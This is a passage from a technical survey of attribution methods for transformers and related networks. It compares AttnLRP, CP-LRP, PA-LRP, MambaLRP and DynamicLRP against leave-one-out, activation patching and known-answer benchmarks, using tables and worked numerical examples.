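Because AttnLRP splits products equally, its scores depend on how a program groups the factors. Weiqiu You and colleagues work through a numerical case in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*. The function is $x_1 x_2 x_3$ and the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. The factor that the program multiplies in last gets 12 and the other two get 6 each, whereas Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out give the same scores for both groupings:

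| Method | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| AttnLRP, $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

In ordinary attention, the softmax sits between the two matrix products, so a program cannot regroup them. Linear attention omits the softmax, so $(QK^{\top})V$ and $Q(K^{\top}V)$ are the same function, where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens. Programmers have good reason to use the second form for long sequences, because it needs much less computation when it doesn't compute a score for every pair of tokens. The equal split gives half the relevance to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys in the first form, but half to the queries in the second.

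Weiqiu You and colleagues built both forms with the same weights. The networks classified handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, with 85% accuracy. The AttnLRP scores from the two networks had a correlation of 0.79. Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out each gave identical scores for both networks, a correlation of 1.0.

Integrated Gradients passed this test, but its scores were no closer to the leave-one-out scores than AttnLRP's were. Its correlation with them was −0.37, while AttnLRP's was 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other. The −0.37 may be unreliable, because the experimenters rescaled each set of scores to sum to one. If they divided by the sum, any set with a negative total had all its signs reversed.

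The grouping problem is mostly harmless when someone explains one model with one fixed program, because the scores come out the same every time. It matters when comparing scores across implementations, or when reading the split between queries and values as a fact about the model. Researchers solved a similar problem with batch normalization in image networks by merging each normalization layer into its neighbour before running LRP. The paper suggests similarly treating a whole attention block as one unit, but does not develop a rule. In the example, treating the function as a single product of three factors would give 8 to each input, regardless of how the program groups them.

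### Agreement with leave-one-out in BERT

The second part of the study used two BERT models with ordinary softmax attention, one fine-tuned on SST film-review sentences and the other on full IMDB reviews. To compute leave-one-out scores, the experimenters used the attention mask to hide one token at a time from the model and recorded the change in the predicted class's logit. For each text, they correlated these scores with each method's scores, then averaged the correlations. They also ran the perturbation test, removing tokens in both orders, to get the curve scores below.

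| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: curve score | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: curve score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP's correlation with leave-one-out is more than twice AttnLRP's. On IMDB the two correlations are nearly equal, which the paper tentatively attributes to more correlated words in longer texts. AttnLRP has better curve scores on SST, while CP-LRP has better scores on IMDB.

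AttnLRP's lead of 0.04 on the SST curve is weak evidence, because a change to one layer can move the score by 0.19. In an experiment described below, the researchers replaced AttnLRP's attention rules with constant weights in only some layers. The curve score was 0.98 when they did this in layers 2 to 12, and 0.79 when they also included layer 1.

The top row is a problem for the use of leave-one-out as the reference. Ranking tokens by their leave-one-out scores gave a worse curve than either version of LRP on both datasets, and on IMDB the curve score was less than half as high. Long reviews tend to repeat an opinion in many words. Removing one of them changes little, so the single-token scores are a poor guide to what happens when many disappear together. (The IMDB curves also removed tokens in blocks of 16, which put scores based on single removals at a further disadvantage.)

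### Results by layer

Weiqiu You and colleagues tested which layers cause the disagreement with leave-one-out by replacing AttnLRP's attention rules with constant attention weights in one layer at a time, in the first few layers, or in the last few. On SST, using constant weights in only the last six layers raised the correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly more than using them in all twelve. Using them in only the first six raised it to 0.29. The most useful single layer was the tenth, which raised it to 0.32.

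They conclude that AttnLRP's softmax rule does the most damage in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results fit this less well. Constant weights in the first seven to nine layers gave the best correlation, 0.30, while constant weights in only the last two lowered it to 0.20, below AttnLRP's own 0.25. However, changing just the last four layers raised the IMDB curve score to 6.75, the same as changing all of them.

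The paper proposes two causes. One is that a softmax returns positive weights by default, so a propagation rule may spread relevance evenly over tokens that supplied no evidence. This explanation fits the older identity rule better than AttnLRP, whose softmax bias absorbs the relevance when all the matching scores are zero.

The other proposed cause is that the softmax rule relies on a linear approximation, which can be badly wrong for a change as large as removing a token. Suppose two tokens both have a matching score of 5, so each has an attention weight of ½. The derivative of the first weight with respect to its own score is ¼, so under the linear approximation, lowering that score to 0 reduces the weight by 1.25, to −0.75. Attention weights can't be negative, and the actual new weight is 0.007.

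This second explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because each switch between CP-LRP and AttnLRP changed both the softmax rule and how the method divides relevance between weights and values.

### Deleting a token or setting it to zero

The way the study removed tokens may also have favored CP-LRP. In the two-token example, masking the first token leaves the second with all the weight. The output then falls from 0.762 to −1, so the first token's leave-one-out score is 1.762. The second token's score is still −0.238.

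Achtibat and colleagues instead set a token's vector to zero in their perturbation tests, so the token stays in the sequence and still takes a share of the attention. This changes the leave-one-out scores considerably:

| | First token (1) | Second token (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, token masked | 1.762 | −0.238 |
| CP-LRP | 0.881 | −0.119 |
| AttnLRP | 0.493 | −0.007 |
| Leave-one-out, token set to zero | 1.031 | 0.031 |
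| Gradient × Input | 1.091 | 0.091 |

All three attribution methods rank the first token above the second, so a test based on ranking alone could not distinguish them. They differ in the sign they give the second token. When measured by masking, the second token counts against the output, so CP-LRP and AttnLRP have the correct sign (AttnLRP only barely) and Gradient × Input does not. When measured by zeroing, the second token counts slightly in favour of the output, so only Gradient × Input has the correct sign, and its scores are also close to the correct sizes.

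For a single head, the link between masking and CP-LRP is easy to write down. If token $i$ has weight $p_i$ and value $v_i$, and the head's output is $y$, masking the token makes the remaining weights grow in proportion until they sum to 1 again. The output therefore changes by

$$\frac{p_i\,(v_i - y)}{1 - p_i},$$

while CP-LRP gives the token $p_i v_i$. Both formulas take the matching scores as given. The exact factor of two between them in the table is a coincidence of the values 1 and −1. If every token had the value 5, masking any one of them would change nothing, while CP-LRP would still give each a positive score.

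In a full BERT model, masking a token also changes the other tokens' vectors, which changes the matching scores in later layers, so the formula only partly applies. A reference based on masking probably still favours a method that treats matching scores as fixed. Replacing tokens with zeros might have produced a smaller gap on SST.

### Leave-one-out as a reference

Weiqiu You and colleagues treat leave-one-out as the ground truth for feature importance, partly because it depends only on the function the model computes. Leave-one-out measures how the output would change if a single token were removed. A user who wants to know only that effect has some reason to prefer CP-LRP for a BERT sentiment classifier, at least on short sentences.

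Leave-one-out measures a token's effect only when all the other tokens are present, which is narrower than measuring how much the token contributed. In the product example, each of the three inputs gets a score equal to the entire output, and when evidence is redundant, every score can be zero. Such effects are normal in transformers. Leemann et al. (2025), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, proved that transformers cannot represent additive functions, in which each token makes its own separate contribution, so a token's effect depends on which other tokens are present.

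The study acknowledges that masking may produce off-distribution inputs, and that its results cover only BERT, a small linear-attention network and a worked example. The difference between the two LRP methods was much smaller in a removal test on newer language models. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected mistakes that Qwen3 models had made when following instructions, writing code, solving mathematics problems or acting as agents. They attributed the difference between the logits of the wrong token and a correct alternative to the input tokens, then masked the highest-scoring input tokens until the wrong token no longer had the highest logit.

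Over 60 cases, this took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with the plain gradient. Tan and colleagues call the two LRP methods comparable. In one case, the model wrote a comma despite a prompt for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas. Both LRP methods gave high scores to words such as "not allowed" and "commas", while the gradient highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean". The criterion for success is loose, however, because any change from the wrong token counts, even a change to another wrong one.

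### Removal tests on internal components

Activation patching is a similar test inside the network. It replaces the activation of one component, such as an MLP, with its activation on a slightly different prompt, and records how the output changes. Because the replacement comes from a real prompt, it is less artificial than a zero. *RelP* used pairs of sentences in which two people's names are swapped, and compared fast approximations of patching with its measured effects. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, LRP with constant attention weights had a correlation of 0.956 with patching, compared with 0.006 for a gradient-based estimate.

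That comparison did not include AttnLRP. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) compared several treatments of attention on the harder task of finding a set of components that can together do the model's work. They kept the highest-ranked attention heads and MLPs unchanged, replaced the activations of all the others with those from a different prompt, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer remained. The score is the area under the resulting curve, averaged over 12 combinations of model and task. A random ranking scores about 0.25.

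| Treatment of attention | Average score |
|---|---|
| Softmax rule that conserves relevance | 0.56 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.72 |
| Ordinary gradient through attention | 0.85 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 |

AttnLRP differs from the ordinary-gradient version only in halving the relevance at each of the two products in attention, so the halving accounts for the rise from 0.85 to 1.32. The rule that conserves relevance in the softmax did worst, which supports Achtibat and colleagues' decision to let the bias absorb some of the relevance. The rule that treats attention weights as constant is at a disadvantage here, because it gives no relevance to a head that affects the output only by changing where later heads attend.

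Arora and colleagues also ranked components by patching them one at a time, which is like leave-one-out for a model's internal components. The better of two versions averaged about 1.15, below AttnLRP, even though patching measures real effects and requires a separate forward pass for each component. As with the IMDB reviews, the effects of single removals only partly predicted which elements matter together. These results concern heads and MLPs, so they do not establish which method scores input tokens better.

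### Sentences in which the decisive word is known

A test with known answers doesn't require removing tokens. Arras and colleagues used subject–verb agreement, where grammar determines which word should decide the answer. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because of "keys", although "cabinet" is nearer. They took about 29,000 sentences from Wikipedia, each with one to four nouns of the opposite grammatical number between the subject and the verb, and used a grammar parser to find the subject. BERT was given the whole sentence with the verb hidden, while GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 were given only the words before the verb.

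The experimenters explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, such as "is" and "are", and kept only the sentences the model got right. The table shows how often at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject. CP-LRP here includes the identity rule for the MLP activations, which the original version lacked.

| Model | AttnLRP | CP-LRP | ALTI-Logit | Gradient size | Gradient × Input | Random |
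|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.775 | 0.688 | | 0.775 | 0.292 | 0.080 |
| BERT large | 0.641 | 0.560 | | 0.555 | 0.212 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.705 | 0.738 | 0.867 | 0.592 | 0.262 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.779 | 0.823 | 0.885 | 0.579 | 0.321 | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.884 | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.283 | 0.365 | 0.241 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.885 | 0.747 | 0.614 | 0.275 | 0.377 | 0.241 |

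ALTI-Logit also treats attention weights and normalization divisors as constants. It divides the final logit among the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, then traces only the attention part back to the input tokens. Arras and colleagues did not adapt it to BERT, which normalizes after each block.

AttnLRP does better than CP-LRP on BERT and much better on Llama, but worse on both GPT-2 models, where ALTI-Logit does best. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal. The cause is probably not GPT-2's mostly negative logits, which can flip the signs of a heatmap, because the methods in this test explain the difference between two logits.

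Judged by the known subject, AttnLRP does better than CP-LRP on BERT base, but CP-LRP did much better in the leave-one-out test on SST, which used a sentiment classifier built from the same kind of model. The difference in tasks may be part of the reason. To choose a verb form, the model has to find the subject among misleading nouns, so a good explanation may need to account for where attention goes. Sentiment depends more on what individual words contribute.

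Gradient × Input does no better than a random ranking on GPT-2 small. The size of the gradient alone matches AttnLRP on BERT base but does barely better than random on Llama. A method's success on one model family is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

The results also depend on the measure. Arras and colleagues calculated the share of positive relevance that fell on the subject. On the smaller Llama model it was 39% for AttnLRP and 22% for CP-LRP, so even the better method placed most of its positive relevance on other words. A fourth measure required a positive score for every subject token and a zero or negative score for every other token. Both versions of LRP did worse than random scores on it, and the researchers concluded that the requirement was unreasonable.

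Known answers also rest on the assumption that a model that gets the verb right did so by using the subject. The opposite-number nouns make this likely, since relying on the nearest noun would often give the wrong verb. But a word such as "these" before the subject also shows that it is plural, and a method that correctly reports the model's use of "these" gets no credit for it. The labels can be wrong too. An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence, even when it belonged to a different verb. On a measure of how high the subject ranks, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 for GPT-2 small with those labels and 0.81 with the correct subjects marked.

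## Positional encodings and newer layer types

To match a verb with its subject, a model has to know the order of the words, and attention alone does not supply it. If the tokens of a sentence change places, each token keeps the same matching scores with the others and the same output, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same treatment. Transformers learn order from positional encodings, which are numbers that depend on where a token stands. (In language models, the mask that hides later tokens also reveals some of the order.)

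BERT, GPT-2 and many vision transformers add a learned vector for each position to the token vector before the first block. Llama, Qwen and Gemma use rotary encodings instead. In every layer, they rotate each query and key by angles proportional to its position, which makes the matching score of two tokens depend on the distance between them. ALiBi, a simpler scheme, lowers each matching score by an amount that grows with the distance.

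The LRP rules described so far carry relevance back to the token vectors but assign none to the positional encodings. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that this discards part of the explanation. In DeiT, a family of vision transformers with learned position vectors, they measured the missing share as 17% of the relevance in the smallest of three models, 22% in the middle one and 9% in the largest.

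### Separate scores for a token and its position

PA-LRP (positional-aware LRP) treats the input as a list of pairs, each containing a token's vector and the encodings of its position, with a separate encoding for every layer that uses one. Elsewhere in the network, PA-LRP follows AttnLRP.

An added encoding needs only the ε-rule. If $E$ is one entry of the token vector, $P$ the matching entry of the position vector and $z = E + P$ their sum, then

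$$R(E) = \frac{E}{E + P + \epsilon}\,R(z), \qquad R(P) = \frac{P}{E + P + \epsilon}\,R(z).$$

Suppose the position part of an input is 0.3, the token part is 0.7, and their sum has a relevance of 2. Dividing that relevance in proportion gives 0.6 to the position and 1.4 to the token. Software that reports only the token's share omits the position's 0.6. If it stops at the sum instead, it reports the full 2 but cannot separate the two shares.

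A rotary encoding is a matrix that multiplies the query and the key. AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally, so the rotation at position $i$ in layer $l$ receives half of what reaches the rotated query $\tilde q$ and half of what reaches the rotated key $\tilde k$:

$$R(P_{i,l}) = \tfrac{1}{2} R(\tilde q_{i,l}) + \tfrac{1}{2} R(\tilde k_{i,l}).$$

If the rotated query has a relevance of 0.4 and the rotated key 0.2, the position gets 0.3. This relevance goes no further back. At the end, PA-LRP adds up the token's entries and the position's entries from all layers, but counts only the positive ones:

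$$R_i = \sum_d \max\bigl(0, R(E_{i,d})\bigr) + \sum_l \sum_d \max\bigl(0, R(P_{i,l,d})\bigr).$$

Bakish and colleagues prove that the rotary rule conserves relevance, assuming the other layers do too. However, AttnLRP's softmax rule does not conserve it, and the final sum would break conservation even if that rule did.

### Results on language models and images

The language tests are Ali and colleagues' insertion and pruning tests, run on two models. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, was fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Llama 3, with 8 billion, answered multiple-choice questions and predicted the next word of Wikipedia text without further training. The table includes a variant that uses the position scores alone.

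| Model and test | AttnLRP | Positions only | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, film reviews: insertion (higher is better) | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| Llama 2, film reviews: pruning error (lower is better) | 6.548 | 6.823 | 6.325 |
| Llama 3, multiple choice: insertion | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| Llama 3, multiple choice: pruning error | 68.856 | 63.141 | 63.424 |
| Llama 3, next word: insertion | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |
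| Llama 3, next word: pruning error | 42.003 | 40.800 | 40.735 |

PA-LRP beats AttnLRP in every row, though by very little on next-word prediction. The largest gain the paper claims is a 51% lower error in the insertion test for TinyLlama, a smaller model. That figure is for the positions-only variant, while the full method's error is 39% lower. In TinyLlama's pruning test, PA-LRP had a slightly higher error than AttnLRP (4.082 against 4.030).

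Position scores alone do about as well as AttnLRP, but they also reflect which words took part in attention, and how strongly. A rotation's relevance is half the relevance of the query and key it multiplies, and those depend on the words. The similar performance therefore doesn't show that position matters as much as content.

The researchers removed image patches from DeiT's inputs, starting with either the least or the most relevant, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. With the least relevant removed first, PA-LRP raised the area from 43.8 to 50.1 on the smallest model, from 50.7 to 53.5 on the middle one and from 52.2 to 55.0 on the largest. With the most relevant removed first, it did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons, by at most 1.2 points. Its maps also matched object outlines a little better, with a pixel accuracy of 76.6% against 74.8% on the smallest model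 and smaller gains on the others. In the example images, position scores cover a whole animal, while AttnLRP's scores are concentrated on patches such as a bird's beak.

### What the positive-only sum discards

PA-LRP can give a token that counts against the output a score of zero, the same as a token that has no effect. A reader therefore cannot use these scores to find out which phrases in a film review counted against a positive verdict.

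The filter can also change the ranking of tokens that support the output, because it acts on single vector entries. Suppose the entries of one token have relevances of 3 and −2.9, and those of another have 1 and 0. The ordinary sums are 0.1 and 1, so the second token ranks higher. The positive-only sums are 3 and 1, so the first token does. Such cancellation within a vector is normal, since single entries have no fixed meaning. Rotating the coordinates of all token vectors, and adjusting the next layer's weights to match, changes the positive-only sums but not the model's function or the ordinary sums.

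For added encodings, the filter is more important than it looks from the formulas, because without it the token's part and the position's part would add up to $R(z)$ again. Software gets that same score by stopping at the sum. The DeiT comparison does not include this simpler score.

When Bakish and colleagues dropped the separate positive sums for each layer in an experiment on Llama 2, the insertion score fell from 0.796 to 0.759 and the pruning error rose from 6.325 to 7.158, both worse than AttnLRP's results. Giving positions a share of the relevance therefore does not by itself explain the improvement. They did not test AttnLRP with a positive-only sum.

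### Position scores from later layers

After the first block, the vector at a position no longer represents only the token there, because attention has mixed in information from other tokens. Ordinary LRP follows relevance back through this mixing, but PA-LRP stops at each layer's rotation and assigns the relevance to the token at that position. Suppose an early layer copies information about "Paris" to a full stop, and later layers retrieve it from there. The full stop then receives the position relevance from the later layers, even though "Paris" was the word that mattered. When added over 32 layers, these scores describe positions in the sequence better than they describe the words at those positions.

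Rotary encodings also affect attention through the distance between two tokens, so if both tokens move ten places to the right, their matching score stays the same. The relevance belongs to the pair, so any division of it between the two positions is a convention.

The rule for ALiBi shows how arbitrary the division of relevance can be. It splits the relevance of the distance between two tokens into a share for each position number, in proportion to that number's size. For tokens 101 and 100, the shares are 101 and −100 times the relevance. For tokens 2 and 1, they are 2 and −1 times, although both pairs are a distance of 1 apart and ALiBi treats them alike. The published formula also omits the minus sign, so its shares do not add up to the original relevance. None of the reported tests uses ALiBi.

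Bakish and colleagues defend position scores with a small model whose output depends only on positions. Its query, key and value weights are all zero, and a fixed bias supplies the content. Existing LRP rules give both tokens a score of zero, which they call unfaithful. But replacing either word would not change the output, so zero is the correct score for each word's effect. Position scores measure the effect of position instead, and it would be clearer to report them separately.

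### Products in gated and state-space layers

Most newer layer types raise the same problem as attention because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. Conservation requires the relevance assigned to the two factors to add up to the total, but it doesn't determine how to divide relevance between them. In the gated MLPs of Llama 2 and Mixtral, splitting relevance equally worked better than treating one factor as constant.

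State-space models need a rule for a different kind of product. Mamba, the best known of them, reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary called the state, so its cost grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. At step $t$ it updates the state $h$ and computes an output $y$:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t.$$

Mamba computes $A$, $B$ and $C$ from the input at each step, so what it keeps and forgets depends on the input. The layer would be linear if all three were fixed. Because they vary with the input, Gradient × Input counts part of the input's influence more than once.

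Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, found that conservation breaks in three parts of Mamba: the SiLU activation, the state update and a gate that multiplies the output. They hold the sigmoid factor in SiLU constant, along with $A$, $B$ and $C$ in the state update, and split the gate's relevance equally. The table shows how the perturbation score, the area between the two removal curves, changes when one rule is omitted.

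| Rules in use | Film-review sentences | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the activation rule | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the gate rule | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Without the state-update rule | 0.577 | 0.144 |

The state-update rule matters by far the most. With all three rules, the ImageNet score is well above the best competing method's score of 2.676. Gradient × Input scores −0.018.

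Holding $A$ constant has the same drawback as holding attention weights constant. Suppose the old state is 4, the new input is 1, $A$ is 0.25 and $B$ is 1. The new state is $1 + 1 = 2$, and a relevance of 2 divides into 1 for the old state and 1 for the new input. The new input also set $A$, which cut the old state's contribution from 4 to 1, but the input gets no relevance for that. A word that erases earlier information from the state can therefore look unimportant.

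The same paper treats one product as having a constant factor and splits another equally. For the gate, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tried both options and kept the one that did better in tests. Researchers have often chosen rules the same way in later work. In their study of single-cell models, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran a faithfulness test on each architecture and kept the best combination of rules. Tan and colleagues chose AttnLRP for its faithfulness even though it relaxes conservation. Choosing rules by their test results is reasonable, but a high score on the test used to select them is weak evidence that they are right.

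### Fused attention code

Fast attention software computes the softmax and both matrix products in a single fused operation and does not store the attention weights. An LRP program that needs those weights to divide relevance therefore cannot read them.

The gradient versions of the rules get around this. Detaching the queries and keys holds the weights constant, as in CP-LRP. Halving the gradient in three places gives AttnLRP, with `halve` defined as before:

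```
# CP-LRP
y = fused_attention(q.detach(), k.detach(), v)

# AttnLRP
y = halve(fused_attention(halve(q), halve(k), v))
```

Someone still has to find the right lines in each model's code and change them.

### Rules for basic operations

DynamicLRP, the method of Lee and Millan Arias, avoids these edits by working on the computation graph, the record that software keeps in order to compute gradients. Each node in the graph is one operation, such as an addition or a matrix product, with links to the operations that supplied its inputs. DynamicLRP breaks fused operations into parts that it already has rules for, or reroutes them. It then works backward from the output:

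1. Wait until an operation has received relevance from every later operation that used its result, then apply the rule for that type of operation.
2. If the rule needs input values that the graph did not store, create a placeholder, which the paper calls a promise, and set the relevance aside in it.
3. Continue down each input branch in search of a stored value, noting the operations along the way.
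4. From the first stored value on each branch, repeat the noted operations in their original order to rebuild the missing input.
5. Once all the inputs are available, divide the relevance and pass it down the branches by the noted operations' own rules.

For example, an addition may receive a reshaped copy of a matrix product. Of these three operations, only the matrix product stores its input, so the program recomputes the product, reshapes it and passes it to the addition.

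Residual connections can deadlock this procedure. The vector that enters a block also goes around it to the addition at the end. The addition must rebuild both of its inputs before it can divide its relevance between them. The search for one input leads to the vector that entered the block, which is still waiting for relevance from inside the block, and that relevance cannot arrive until the addition has divided its own. DynamicLRP resolves the deadlock by letting the search move past the waiting operation to fetch the value, while holding the relevance back until everything has arrived.

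Relevance passes through each operation only once, so running time scales with model size as it does for an ordinary backward pass. Extra memory grows with the number of promises. A standard vision transformer, ViT-B-16, needed 224 promises for its 779 operations.

Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance at additions in proportion to the absolute size of each input. This is a weakness, because a branch that lowers the sum appears to support it. If the inputs are 3 and −1 and the relevance is 2, the shares are 1.5 and 0.5, whereas the ε-rule gives 3 and −1. Bach and colleagues used this kind of rule to show that conservation alone does not make an explanation sensible.

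### Coverage and faithfulness

Lee and Millan Arias report 99.92% coverage, which leaves 25 of 31,465 operations without a rule. One is in a speech model, and the other 24 are all instances of the same array-splitting operation in Mamba. Rules for both types of operation would be easy to add. Until then, relevance cannot pass through those 24 points, even though 99.3% of Mamba's operations have a rule.

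Having a rule for an operation also does not mean that the rule suits every place the operation appears. In Mamba, the state update and the gate both contain multiplications, but MambaLRP treats them differently, and the ablation shows how much the state-update rule matters. In Llama's usual code, RMSNorm also multiplies a vector by a factor computed from that vector. CP-LRP and AttnLRP give this factor no relevance, while an equal split would give it half. A single rule for multiplication cannot fit all these cases. Lee and Millan Arias did not test DynamicLRP's faithfulness on Mamba.

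They did test it on four other models. On ViT-B-16, using rules that skip the softmax, it matched AttnLRP's perturbation score of 1.46. On VGG16, an older image network, it scored 1.77, compared with 1.69 for Zennit, an established LRP library. For question answering on SQuAD v2, the highest-scoring token lay in the marked answer for 93.7% of questions with RoBERTa-large and 95.1% with Flan-T5-large. Achtibat and colleagues reported a similar 94% for AttnLRP, but on a larger Flan-T5 model, so the results are not directly comparable.

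On ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP completed 9.7 iterations per second, compared with 6.0 for AttnLRP's original software and 59.9 for Gradient × Input. It used more memory than AttnLRP (1.6 GB against 0.96 GB) because it keeps the whole computation graph. On VGG16, it was slower than Zennit (21.8 iterations per second against 29.4) and again needed more memory. This speed and memory use seem acceptable for a method that needs no changes to the model, at least up to about a billion parameters, the largest size the paper calls practical on consumer hardware.

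### Accuracy inside the network

Activation patching measures the effect of replacing one component's activation, so it can check the rules at intermediate layers. Multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient gives a fast estimate of that effect. *RelP* replaces the gradient with the corresponding factor from LRP.

The paper lists holding attention weights constant as one of its rules, but its experiments used the ordinary gradient for attention instead. The correlation of 0.956 quoted earlier for GPT-2 Large therefore comes from the rules for normalization and activations. The table gives correlations with measured patching effects over 100 pairs of prompts, first for the gradient and then for LRP. The residual stream is the running vector to which each block adds its output.

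| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

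LRP gives the better estimate almost everywhere, and usually by a wide margin in the residual stream. However, rules that work well in a small model may not carry over to a larger one. The two Qwen2 models use the same rules, but the correlation for MLP outputs is 0.98 in the small model and 0.62 in the large one. Depth is unlikely to be the main reason, since the models have 24 and 28 layers. The prompts also all come from a single task, identifying which of two people receives an object.

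*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) used the same task to check scores for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B. The method carries the output vector of the predicted word backward through the network and scores each component by its dot product with the propagated vector. By default, it gives half the weight to the values, a quarter each to the queries and keys, and half to each branch of a gated MLP, the same split as AttnLRP.

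The scores correlated at 0.80 with measured patching effects, and the two rankings shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 heads have almost no effect and their order is mostly noise. Among the heads that do have an effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and every sign agreed. The rules are therefore good at finding the few heads that matter.

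Jantsch and colleagues also measured how much relevance the softmax bias absorbs. On 200 factual prompts, it absorbed about 2.3% per layer, which they call a small proportion, but over 32 layers this adds up to roughly 74% of the logit. That is consistent with the gap they measured at the input, where the scores differed from the logit by 73% of its size on average, compared with 101% for Gradient × Input. AttnLRP's division can therefore rank tokens well in a deep model even when its scores account for only about a quarter of the output.

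The same study varied how a gated MLP's relevance is divided between the gate and the other branch. The test removes or keeps the top-ranked elements, and higher scores are better. For tokens in film reviews, an equal split scored 38.3, close to the best result of 38.9. For internal components in the two-person task, an equal split scored 87.7, while giving 90% to the gate and 10% to the other branch scored 153.4. Scores can exceed 100 because leaving out components that oppose the answer raises the answer's probability above its original value. No single division was best for both, but the experiment does not isolate the cause because the tasks differ as well as the elements scored.

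## Why scores for single time steps can mislead

With time series, scores can mislead a reader even when the propagation rules divide a network's output exactly among its inputs. A single time step means little on its own, and a zero baseline may be an ordinary reading. Neighbouring steps also depend on one another, so changing one alone can produce a series that never occurs. If the series has several channels, the scores may mark the right moment but the wrong channel.

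### Correct scores that explain nothing

*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that classifies the frequency of a single sine wave. As with the hum in the vibration data, no single peak or trough matters.

A linear model shows the consequence. It reads a series of $N = 2{,}560$ steps and measures how strongly a wave with 16 cycles is present:

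$$f(x) = \frac{2}{N} \sum_n x_n \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi \cdot 16\, n}{N}\right).$$

If the input is exactly that wave, the output is 1 and step $n$ has a score of $(2/N)\cos^2(2\pi \cdot 16\,n/N)$. The scores sum to the output, and all 32 peaks and troughs get the same score, about 0.0008.

A model that measures only loudness, $f(x) = (2/N) \sum_n x_n^2$, also outputs 1 for this wave. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives every step exactly the same score as before, so the 2,560 scores don't show whether the model detects frequency or loudness.

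Vielhaben and colleagues show a similar case in a trained network that classifies speakers as male or female from raw recordings. The relevance was spread fairly evenly over the loud part of the signal, and the network's reliance on vocal pitch became visible only when they moved the relevance from time steps to frequencies.

Scoring larger units helps in some cases. For a heart trace, *UniCoMTE* (2025) looks for stretches of particular leads that would change the diagnosis if they were different, and usually needs only two. This is much easier to read than a score for every sample, but a marked stretch still doesn't show which property of the signal mattered there.

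### The preference for similar examples

People also find signals harder to read than pictures or text. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data* (Rojat, Puget and colleagues, 2021) points out that people hear sound everywhere but are not used to seeing it as a curve. The paper suggests that judging explanations by eye may therefore work less well for time series.

Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, asked 455 people without machine-learning expertise to choose between pairs of explanations, and collected 4,970 valid responses. In one task, the explanations were for a network's classifications of heartbeats from electrocardiograms. Three of the methods coloured the trace according to their scores, and the fourth showed training heartbeats that produced similar activations in the network's last convolutional layer. Participants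 chose the similar heartbeats in 84.8% of the comparisons that included them, while the three coloured overlays were each chosen in between 32.8% and 42.0% of theirs.

Vielhaben and colleagues cite this study as support for their argument about time series, but it doesn't show that score overlays are worse for time series than for images. Participants preferred similar examples for images too, and slightly more often (89.6%). Text was the exception, with participants choosing a word-highlighting method in 70.4% of its comparisons.

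The explanation people prefer also may not be the most faithful one. The overlays sometimes marked flat stretches of the trace instead of the spikes, and participants may have rejected them for that reason even if the network used the flat stretches. Similar heartbeats look convincing, but they don't show which part of the heartbeat the network relied on. Using them also means showing other patients' data, a privacy risk that Jeyakumar and colleagues discuss.

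### Baselines that carry information

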